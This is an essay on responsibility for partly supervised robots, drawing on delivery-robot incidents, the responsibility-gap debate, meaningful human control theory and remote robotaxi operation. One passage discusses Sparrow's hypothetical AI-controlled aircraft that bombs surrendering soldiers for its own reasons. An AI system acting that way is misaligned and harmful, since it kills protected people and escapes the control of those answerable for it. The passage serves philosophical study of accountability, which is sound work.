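# Less-than-autonomous robots: keeping human responsibility traceable without full autonomy

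## What less-than-autonomous robots are and what problem they are meant to solve

A less-than-autonomous robot does parts of a task by itself, while a person makes, approves or can change some of the decisions. Such robots carry meals along pavements, drive taxis, help surgeons operate and fly over battlefields. Under full autonomy, no person makes, approves or can change any decision between the start of the task and its end. Some philosophers, engineers and regulators think that robots can be useful without full autonomy, and that supervision has a moral advantage because somebody can still answer for any harm the robot does.

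In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reached a street corner near Hollywood High School in Los Angeles, where yellow tape closed off the scene of a suspected shooting. Serve's rules required a human operator to monitor and assist the robot at every intersection. According to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn’t have because humans told it* (2022), the operator took over at the corner and paused at the tape. Bystanders then lifted the tape and seemed to wave the robot through, and the operator drove it into the crime scene. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the robot would never have crossed on its own, and the company attributed the incident to "human error" in a statement in Gizmodo's *Food Delivery Robot Crashed a Crime Scene*.

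That account comes from Serve, the company. William Gude, who filmed the scene, told Gizmodo that the robot kept trying to get around the tape, but bystanders could not have seen whether software or a person was steering. If Serve's version is right, the robot stopped where it should have, a person made the wrong decision, and the company could say afterwards that a person had made it.

### How much the person does

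The Hollywood operator was using teleoperation, in which a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. A photograph in Caplin News' *‘It’s kind of adorable’* shows one of Serve's operators doing this with a gaming controller. In remote assistance, a person at a distance answers the robot's question or suggests an action but does not steer. In supervised operation, the robot carries out the task while a supervisor watches and can advise, approve or stop it. A fully autonomous robot operates without a person in any of these roles.

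A robot can pass through several of these modes on one trip. Serve's robot drove itself along the block, and a person took control at the corner. Serve's competitor Starship left the decision to cross to its software. According to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), road crossings are the most complex part of the job, and its robots cross only when they judge it safe, sometimes starting across and reversing when a car appears.

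The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a finer division in 1978, with ten levels describing how a person and a computer can share a decision. In the version given in *Autonomy*, a reference text on human-robot interaction, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and only one at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person afterwards only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program selects the action for reporting. At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

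The step from level 6 to level 7 matters most for responsibility, because level 6 is the last at which a person can prevent the action in question, though a supervisor at level 7 may still be able to stop the robot before its next action. The researchers Miller and Parasuraman, whom *Autonomy* cites, add that such scales work best for single subtasks, and that one number for a whole job is an average. Serve's robot was near the top of the scale on ordinary pavement and at the bottom at the tape, so calling it a level 5 robot would describe neither situation.

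### Two meanings of autonomy, and three kinds of answering

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts without outside control. *Autonomy* gives a practical measure for mobile robots, which is how long a person can neglect the machine. A robot vacuum cleaner does well by that measure.

Philosophers use "autonomy" in a different sense that doesn't apply to a vacuum cleaner. For the philosopher Robert Sparrow, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect ends it has in some sense chosen. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that an agent with this kind of autonomy is morally responsible for its actions and that nobody else is. A robot can be fully autonomous in the engineering sense defined above without having ends of its own. Such a robot can't be blamed for what it does, but it doesn't follow that a person must be to blame instead.

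"Responsibility" also has several meanings. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with an account on which holding people morally responsible means expecting them to explain what they intended and believed, or thinking that resentment, blame or praise would be fair. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain an outcome and accept consequences for it. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that this duty is always owed to some forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. A court or the public could be such a forum. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. It can exist without moral fault. Under strict liability, for example, a firm may have to pay for damage that it took every reasonable care to avoid.

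In Hollywood, these did not all fall to the same party. The operator made a poor judgement and perhaps deserves some blame, but Serve explained the event to the press and promised better procedures. Neither TechCrunch nor Gizmodo mentions any damage, so there was probably nothing to be liable for.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible. Matthias's argument for the gap starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they could control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the instructions determine who had control. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible, since everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle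 has agreed to that.

Matthias considers machines that learn while they work. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that steers itself around obstacles. After crossing each stretch of ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly, and the data that led to the choice did not exist until the vehicle had reached Mars. Matthias reasons in the same way about a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Its makers may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors along the way, and the makers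 cannot predict which ones.

Makers who cannot predict a particular error can often predict how frequent errors will be, and we do blame people for running known risks. If a firm sold heaters knowing that one in ten thousand would catch fire, we would still blame it for the fires even though it could not predict which houses would burn. Matthias dismisses such figures because a statistic does not guarantee against error, but he partly concedes the point in a note allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. His argument is strongest when the maker has disclosed a reasonable risk, the user has reasonably accepted it, and the harm still occurs.

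Sparrow asks who would be to blame for a war crime in which an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if its choice grew out of what it learned later, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The case for blaming the officer who sent the aircraft seems stronger, since artillery officers answer for shells that land off target, but it weakens as the weapon chooses more of its own targets, because the officer then has less control over who dies.

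Sparrow argues that we cannot hold the machine responsible either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people would find morally compelling, and we cannot do that to a machine. If we could, the machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be held responsible.

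Sparrow's aircraft has reasons and something like goals, which a delivery robot lacks. Sparrow also grants that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Matthias's version of the argument therefore matters more for most working robots, because it requires only that nobody could foresee or control the outcome.

### Ways of dealing with the gap

One could hold the robot itself responsible. Thomas Hellström, whose proposal Johnson discusses, suggests that advanced robots will respond to praise and blame, much as a learning program responds to reward signals. Johnson objects that the argument ultimately rests on people's inclination to treat robots as responsible, which doesn't justify doing so. Engineers should correct a robot's software after an accident, but this is maintenance and doesn't make the robot responsible.

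Society could also accept the responsibility gap and share the cost, as it already does when an accident is nobody's fault. Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as ways to do so. That might be enough for the stranded executive, but it is a poor answer to a death, because relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened, as Sparrow says of war. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for military robots. A volunteer has less reason to complain of unfairness than someone made a scapegoat, but volunteering doesn't give them any more control over the robot.

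Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons unless someone can justly be held responsible for their decisions. Matthias thinks a general ban is unrealistic because tasks such as planetary exploration and automated diagnosis are too complex for simple programs that engineers can verify.

The remaining possibility is to keep a person involved, and Johnson gives the best argument for it. Funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence how robots develop, whereas Matthias and Sparrow write as though each technical advance led to the next until the machines were beyond control. Johnson cites a 2012 US Department of Defense report that put less weight on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decisions. Even if people accepted an uncontrollable machine, they would still have to choose whether to hold anyone responsible for it, so any responsibility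 gap would result from human choice.

Rieder, Hutler and Mathews (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*, also argue that the ethics of robots should begin with existing, limited machines instead of imagined ones that match human autonomy. Building such imagined machines might itself be wrong. They call existing robots "semi-autonomous" because the robots' ability to choose and act is limited in several ways. They compare these robots with animals and with people whose capacities are still developing or have diminished, which is close to the category in which Sparrow put child soldiers. However, their term describes what a machine is capable of, so a semi-autonomous robot in their sense could still be running with nobody in charge of it.

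### The two claims

The case for less-than-autonomous robots comes down to two claims:

1. Most of the practical benefit of full autonomy survives when a person supervises the robot.
2. Supervision keeps a person accountable for what the robot does.

Matthias had already rejected the first. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. One could insist that an expert check every diagnosis, but if there were an expert for every machine, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". He adds that some machines work too fast for human control, or have information their operators lack.

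Delivery companies no longer assign roughly one expert to each machine, as the objection assumes they do. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that one remote operator in Seoul can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. The 99.2 percent is a share of distance travelled, so at the current 7,000 kilometres or so a month, a person would have to step in on about 56 kilometres. These are the company's own figures, for a fleet of just over 20 robots in one district, and a share of distance can make the robots look more independent than they are if the difficult moments come in short stretches. Lee's report does not support the claim in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) that staff steer the Seoul robots through every crosswalk. Rojas also reports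 that new software has cut interventions by Serve's supervisors by a third. So supervision can take little staff time per robot, at least for small, slow machines that can stop and wait.

The Hollywood case suggests that having a supervisor is not enough to establish the second claim. Kashani said that people need enough context to make good decisions. If the operator lacked it, some of the fault lies with whoever designed the job. Sparrow raises a harder case, in which a fighter pilot fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision, but on grounds supplied by the computer. A supervisor in that position may, like Sparrow's officer, be punished for something outside their control. Philosophers have therefore asked for two conditions beyond the presence of a human. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (the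 tracking condition), and the outcome must lead back to someone who understood the system and their own responsibility for it (the tracing condition).

Either claim can be true without the other. A company that hires one driver for each robot knows whom to ask after an accident but saves very little labour. A company with one supervisor for a hundred robots saves a great deal, but that supervisor may be approving requests without looking at them. The Seoul operators no longer have to watch every robot constantly, and the system gives them a task when a robot needs help. This accounts for much of the service's efficiency, but it also means that a supervisor may not be watching when a robot goes wrong and the system doesn't assign a task.

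## What it takes for a robot's act to be traceable to a person

Philosophers and engineers have given different reasons why an inquiry should look beyond the robot when it causes harm while nobody is watching it. They have also tried to say which people the inquiry should look for, and what those people must have known and been able to do.

### Why the chain should not end at the robot

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its own values might not be responsible, because of how it came by those values. Most arguments against holding robots responsible point instead to something robots lack, such as consciousness or the capacity to suffer. A roboticist can always answer those arguments by promising to build the missing feature into the next model, but that promise doesn't answer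 Hakli and Mäkelä's objection.

The idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann does philosophy twelve hours a day, every day, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has worked out over years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, like Ann, approves of her life when she reflects on it. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although nothing in their present psychology distinguishes them.

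For Hakli and Mäkelä, a robot is in Beth's position because engineers choose its basic aims and it cannot get rid of them. This is also true of a robot that learns. It needs some objective, such as a reward function to maximise, before it will learn anything, and that objective guides all its later learning.

Genes and upbringing shape people too, but Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of shaping matters, and that engineering is closer to the dean's brainwashing than to growing up. Yet they accept Mele's view that a value can be compelled without any agent behind it, so evolution could compel values as well as an engineer can. Babies, for example, don't choose hunger or fear. The difference must then be that adults can revise much of what they started with. Hakli and Mäkelä give the example of a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing and ends up a peace activist.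 Their argument works well enough for a delivery robot, which can't reconsider whether delivering meals is worthwhile, but it wouldn't be convincing for a robot that could give up its original aims for good reasons.

In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) start from the fact that engineers can copy and update robots. Suppose a robot has done something terrible and we ask it for an explanation. It might reply that it is only an exact copy of the robot we want. Engineers normally fix a fault in every copy, but if robots were moral agents, this would mean correcting some of them for things they had never done. The note compares the copies to drivers who all roll through the same stop sign. If one hits a child, we don't blame the others for the injury. Or the robot might reply that its software has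 been updated since the act. A person who has sincerely reformed still has to answer for an old crime, but it is unclear how far, if at all, an updated robot should answer for what it did under an earlier release.

These puzzles are less serious than they look. A serial number and a software log would usually identify the machine. A recall is a repair and need not count as blame. People also still answer for what they did twenty years ago, even if they have changed a great deal since. The note's argument depends mainly on a different claim, that robots do not care what happens to them or to anyone else. St Amant and colleagues argue that because robots do not care, we have no real way to hold one accountable except to change its program. This is close to Sparrow's argument about punishment, and it would fail for a machine that did care.

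Even then, the people behind the machine would still bear some responsibility. A robot and its maker could both be responsible for one death, just as two people can.

### From guidance control to tracking

Campaigners and diplomats were calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied an influential theory, based on an account of ordinary human responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes like any other event. This matters for robots because if responsibility required a power to escape causation that only humans had, handing any decision to a machine might end that responsibility.

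Fischer and Ravizza say that people are responsible for an action when they have *guidance control* over it, which has two parts. First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons. An agoraphobic man may see someone in the street whom he could safely rescue, agree that he ought to, and still be unable to leave the house. His decision-making does not respond even to a strong reason that he recognises. Second, the process must be the person's own. People make it their own by believing, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for what they do. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted that method and can't blame the coin afterwards. Beth does not meet this second condition, because she never adopted the values that the brainwashers gave her.

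Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the robot as part of the process through which people act. On this view, they recast responsiveness to reasons as the tracking condition and ownership as the tracing condition.

To make tracking precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose we watch Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. In fact rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final, which he also won. Play resumes and he wins again. Our belief is true and we had good grounds for it, but we would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For Nozick, that means we did not know it. The corresponding test for a machine uses two conditionals, where P is a fact that matters morally, such as the presence of children near a target:

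- If P were not so, the system would not act as if P.
- If P were so, the system would act as if P.

The system must also respond to people's moral reasons. If the relevant people had good reason to call off an attack, the system would have to change its behaviour accordingly.

A well-known image classifier shows how a machine can get the right results and still fail. It learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which most of the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow. It then labelled new pictures of the same kind correctly, but only by detecting the snow. Let P be "this animal is a wolf". The first conditional fails because the classifier answers "wolf" when shown a husky in snow. The second fails too, because it should answer "husky" when shown a wolf on grass. More pictures of wolves in snow would have improved its score without fixing either failure.

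A pavement robot could have the same defect if it stopped at police tape because it had learned to avoid yellow strips. It would do well in Los Angeles but might drive through the blue and white tape that British police use. A long record of successful trips is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless the trips include cases where the misleading cue is present without the important fact, or the fact without the cue.

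No machine will satisfy the conditionals everywhere, so somebody has to set a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a service robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. They also point out that engineers can change the surroundings instead of the robot. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still meet the threshold if it drives only in lanes without them.

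### Tracing an outcome to someone who understood

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be too drunk at that moment to respond to reasons. We still hold him responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace the crash to that person instead. In both cases we look back from the harm to a time when someone understood what they were doing and could have done otherwise.

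The person who understood the robot may not be the person at its controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who by default defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in an emergency. A pilot who finds that the system leaves no way to avoid a crash may be responsible for failing to check it before the flight. But pilots cannot inspect everything themselves and have to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If the pilot made every reasonable check, responsibility traces back to whoever left the fault in the system or made it too hard to find. Designers therefore have a duty to build machines that users can question and check.

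The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the robot's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, the robot's abilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justly hold them to account for those effects. The condition is not met if one person meets the first requirement and another meets the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that the commanders, not they, are accountable for its use. The commanders accept that they are accountable, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though nobody has bad intentions and every fact about the weapon is known to someone.

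Organisations often go wrong in this way, so the condition is useful before an accident as well as after one. Someone who knows the robot's limits and knows they will have to answer for what it does has a reason to keep it out of situations it can't handle.

### The supply convoy

St Amant and colleagues work through an imagined case in more detail. A US Army convoy is carrying supplies from Kuwait to bases in Iraq. It travels in segments, each with a crewed vehicle in front and four or five driverless trucks behind. Insurgents along the route are known to cut into convoys, cause an accident and ambush whoever stops, so the convoy is to stop only in an emergency. In a small town, a young man steps into the road between the trucks. He may be part of an ambush or just want to cross.

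The note applies two criteria to the people involved. *Foresight* means they could have predicted the moral implications of the robot's behaviour, including those that come from its limitations. *Alternatives* means they could have considered other courses of action to avoid a bad result. Both criteria depend on a fair opportunity, so nobody has to answer for what they could not have foreseen or changed. The people who might be responsible fall into three groups: *command*, who plan and run the operation; *technical*, who build the robot or verify what it can do; and *protocol*, who design the procedures and training for working with it.

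The note divides the incident into eight events:

1. *The man steps into the road ahead of a driverless truck.* The truck does not control this, so the question of accountability for the robot does not arise.
2. *The truck detects him.* If a sudden dust storm had hidden him, nobody would be accountable. If the truck had missed him in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation would be. The designers of its sensors would be accountable too if they had not told the commander about relevant limits.
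3. *The truck hits him.*
4. *The truck brakes to a halt.*
5. *The truck reports the collision to the lead driver, the other trucks and the commander.* A bad report could come from the machine or from poor procedures and training, so both technical and protocol staff might have to answer for it.
6. *The truck detects no gunfire or explosions.* Gunfire would have meant an ambush. The response would then have depended on the commander's plans and perhaps on a choice by the driver. The note doesn't follow this branch, because it is so uncertain what each person could have predicted.
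7. *The truck sends a summary to the driver and the other trucks.* The same people may be accountable as for the first report.
8. *The driver goes back to help.* This is a human judgement, which the note connects to the ethical reasoning that the Army teaches its soldiers.

St Amant and colleagues do not analyse the collision and the braking separately, although the man's family would ask about these first. The truck detects the man, hits him and only then brakes. It may have had no room to stop. If so, nobody had an alternative in the last second, but the commander knew that pedestrians might cut in and may have been able to choose a lower speed through towns. If the technical staff had overstated how quickly the truck could stop, they would share the responsibility. Alternatively, the truck may have had room to stop but kept going because its instructions did not class a man in the road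 as an emergency. In that case, somebody wrote or approved that instruction with this kind of situation in mind, and both criteria are plainly met. That would not settle whether the decision was wrong, since stopping might have cost the crew their lives.

The method is good at identifying people to question, but St Amant and colleagues leave open how to divide the blame among them. It also benefits from its military setting, because an army has an explicit hierarchy and trained people in defined roles, whereas the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may never have read the manual.

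### Responsibility for quite autonomous machines

Several people could be responsible for what the truck did, even though nobody in the convoy was steering it. Some philosophers think this is normal. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but denies that it acts independently. People set its goals, monitor it, and can stop or modify it. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because he or she planned the robbery and supervises it.

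Identifying which human has the adult's part is harder. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. After a driver died in a Tesla on autopilot that May, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks both companies could be right, since the answer depends on whether a driver is actively supervising the car or its makers are monitoring and adjusting it. To find the responsible people, he asks who is supervising the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works.

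These questions can have different answers in a single case. The Tesla driver could take the wheel, but the company had decided how the car drove and presumably knew more about what its sensors might miss. Nyholm concedes that real responsibility gaps could appear if people lost control of a robot altogether.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people are responsible in Nyholm's examples but denies that they are collaborating with the robots. Even on the theory of joint action most favourable to Nyholm's view, each party must intend that *they* do the thing. A passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car only has to drive to the address. The car is an instrument, much like a police dog. We already have rules for people who breed, train and handle dangerous dogs. Trainers must make the dog reasonably controllable and warn buyers of the risks, and handlers must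 keep it away from bystanders. Köhler thinks similar but stricter rules should apply to robots, since people have more control over how robots behave than over how dogs do.

This account doesn't depend on whether a car can have intentions, and it clearly answers the problem of unpredictability. If nobody can predict what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless, and the people who send it are responsible for the results. If the robot is reliable but has a small, unavoidable chance of failing, and everyone has taken proper care, then a failure is an accident and no one is to blame.

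Matthias would call some of those accidents responsibility gaps. He and Köhler would agree on what happened but disagree about whether it presents a special problem. The comparison with dogs is limited because we learn little about other dogs when a well-trained one bites someone, but when one of ten thousand robots with the same software fails, the maker learns something about the others. So even if the first failure is nobody's fault, it is much harder to say that about the fifth.

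*Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman (Technology and Society, 2017), develops Johnson's view, discussed earlier, that gaps result from human choices. They argue that responsibility depends on practices, such as job descriptions, training, professional codes and laws, through which people learn what others expect of them. With a robot that finds its own way around a hospital, the engineers must test it, the buyer must check that it will not disrupt existing procedures, and the hospital must train the staff who use it. Johnson and Noorman want these duties settled early in development, because later on the design may have ruled some of them out. But even when a gap results from human choices, an injured patient who knows that the hospital could have assigned someone to check the robot still doesn't know who should have checked it.

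### Whether traceability requires less autonomy

If people can be responsible for machines that run by themselves, why should anyone make the effort to supervise those machines?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of this objection. They discuss a dispute over autonomous weapons in which Peter Asaro insists that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, while Mark Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that procedures alone will give commanders the understanding they need. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, has listed what a general would have to assess before launching such a weapon, including whether it can operate lawfully in that particular place,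 whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off at once.

Logically, then, the objection succeeds. A passenger lift has no attendant, but investigators still know to question the maker, the owner and the inspector after an accident. But a lift only moves up and down a shaft, whereas someone who sends a fully autonomous robot into a busy street has to foresee everything important beforehand, because they cannot intervene later. A supervisor who can see what is happening and stop the robot has a second opportunity to notice a problem and choose an alternative. The supervisor may also respond to things the robot's software does not track, such as a frightened crowd.

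This changes the second claim made for less-than-autonomous robots, that supervision keeps a person accountable. Supervision is one way to do this, and simplifying the robot's surroundings is another. Supervision is most useful when events are too varied to foresee but slow enough for a person to step in.

### When a name is too easy to find

The opposite worry is that the traceability test is impossible to fail. Every robot has designers, buyers and owners, and Nyholm's clearest example of a responsibility gap is a military robot that appears on the battlefield out of nowhere. If any human connection is enough, a company can pass the test by appointing someone to take the blame.

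The conditions give some protection against this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is not in meaningful control, and St Amant and colleagues require a fair opportunity to foresee and avoid the harm. The phrase "in the position to understand" is the weak point, because an employer could claim that any supervisor who had sat through a training course was in that position.

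How far back an inquiry goes can affect which people a robot's act is traced to. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. Parks (2025) recounts the official findings in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*. The car's software detected her six seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification of her. By design, it also suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying enough attention. The driver is the easiest person to name, but someone also decided to rely on the driver's attention instead of emergency braking, and it was easy to foresee that this attention could lapse.

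Parks concludes that nobody was in a position to recognise the pedestrian's need and respond to it. That may be true of the last six seconds, but tracing also covers the months before. Drawing on the ethics of care, Parks proposes testing instead whether a recognisable person can explain the harm, apologise and repair it. This works better as a test of accountability than of blame, because a company can do all three after an accident that was nobody's fault.

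A fair method must therefore allow for the result that no one is to blame, as Köhler's does. If an inquiry would have produced a culprit whatever the facts were, its result is not evidence against that person.

### Which reasons, and whose

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in the tracking condition, because the reasons a system should track could be motivating or normative. A *motivating* reason is what moves someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, but it is going to stay dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Later writers on meaningful human control have often said that a system should track people's intentions and plans, which are motivating reasons.

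Veluwenkamp considers this a mistake. Drug addicts act on powerful motives, but according to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, they lack the ability to act on their good reasons to stop. The difference between motives and normative reasons affects how a robot should behave. If a driver intends to turn right but has not seen a cyclist, a car that tracks the driver's intention will turn, while a car that tracks normative reasons will wait.

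But if the reasons that count are normative, tracking may not show who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same basic reasons. The fact that braking would save a life is then a reason for the designer, the operator and the regulator, so a car that responds to it is not tracking the reasons of any one of them in particular. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking to describe how the system should behave and tracing to identify who is responsible.

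An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supports this. To carry out an unlawful attack, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. They say the tracking condition is satisfied, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it is not satisfied. Yet the commander is obviously responsible, so a failure of tracking cannot be enough to clear people of responsibility. Separating the two conditions gives the sensible result that the weapon behaved as no weapon should and the commander is to blame.

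Veluwenkamp also separates whether someone is responsible from whether anyone can find out who it is. When many people contribute to an opaque learning system, one of them may be responsible without anyone being able to identify them. Better records might help identify that person, but more theory will not.

### Putting the conditions into practice

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) tries to turn the theory into something engineers can use. The result is a diagram of everyone and everything that can influence a machine, with the machine and its user at the centre and a remote supervisor close by. Further out are the designers, the people who train users, and the machine's surroundings, and beyond them are regulators and society. Designers fill in the diagram for their own system and ask how each person or body can exert control,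 what they know, and how they could improve the machine or its use after something goes wrong.

Two of the nine principles behind the diagram add to the original theory. One is redundancy, which means there should be a backup if the normal form of control fails. The other is continual updating, because users learn from experience and makers change the software, so a chain of control that was sound when a robot went on sale may no longer be sound two years later.

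The diagram is better suited to tracing than to tracking. Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture, and that designers will have to define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. The diagram can show that a remote supervisor exists, but not whether that person could recognise a mistake by the robot and act in time. Somebody has to test the robot and its supervisor together to find that out.

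### Questions to ask about any robot

A designer can ask these questions before a robot goes into use, and a judge can ask them after an accident:

1. Which facts and moral reasons must the robot respond to in this task, and who decided that?
2. If one of those facts were different while everything else looked the same, would the robot behave differently? Has anyone tested this?
3. Who understands what the robot can't do and also knows that they will have to answer for it? Is this one person, or two people with half the knowledge each?
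4. What could that person have foreseen with the information they had at the time?
5. What else could they have done, and did they have the time and authority to do it?
6. If they lacked the information, time or authority, who put them in that position?
7. What would have to be true for nobody to be to blame, and who would then explain the harm and put it right?

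## Choosing which decisions the person keeps

### Four stages of a task

A supervisor who made all of a robot's decisions would be doing the whole job, so a designer has to choose which ones to reserve for a person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed a model that separates these decisions by dividing a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do each of these to a different degree. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as an expansion of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

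The model helps identify what a person contributed to a decision. Sparrow's fighter pilot chooses the action after a computer has done the analysis. A remote assistant who identifies what a car's sensors have detected does the analysis and leaves the choice of action to the car. In both cases a company could say that a human was involved, but an inquiry would need to ask the two people different questions.

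It also weakens the assumption that a person must lose whatever control a machine gains. Reinmund and colleagues cite several critics of that assumption, including Ben Shneiderman, who argues that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control. A robot that drives itself perfectly can still leave the choice of destination entirely to its user.

### Six arrangements

Most ways of dividing decisions between a robot and its supervisor are versions of the six below, and working robots usually combine several.

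| Arrangement | Who decides | If the person stays silent | What it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The person, from moment to moment | The robot should stop | Short, slow, awkward movements | The person sees too little, or sees it too late |
| Approval of each act | The person, on the robot's proposal | The robot waits | Rare or irreversible acts | Approval becomes a habit |
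| Approval of a plan | The person, once, for a whole sequence | The robot stays where it is | Slow-changing places and long signal delays | Conditions differ from the plan |
| Veto within a time limit | The robot, unless the person objects | The robot acts | Frequent acts that are easy to reverse | Nobody was there to object |
| Answers to the robot's questions | The robot, using the person's answer | The robot waits, works out its own answer or enters a fallback state | Occasional ambiguity | The answer is wrong, or the robot never asks |
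| Limits with later review | The person sets the limits, and the robot decides each case | The robot carries on within the limits | Very fast or very frequent acts | The limits omit a case, and the review comes after the harm |

### Driving from a distance

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their staff help driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's specialists can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them. Tesla allows direct control as a last resort. The company wrote in its reply that remote staff may take over a robotaxi only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

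The speed cap makes sense because of the delay in the video link. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, research suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and about 4 metres at 30 mph.

Low speed has not prevented collisions. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five crashes with a remote operator driving. In Austin in July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not proceed, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In Dallas in August 2026, an operator trying to free a car from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV touched the SUV at 0.4 mph. Lambert adds that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would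 not show takeovers that ended without a crash. Nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene.

Operators also take over in the hardest moments. Motorhead (2026) notes in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that in four of the five crashes, the car had already stopped or could not proceed. The same newsletter found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

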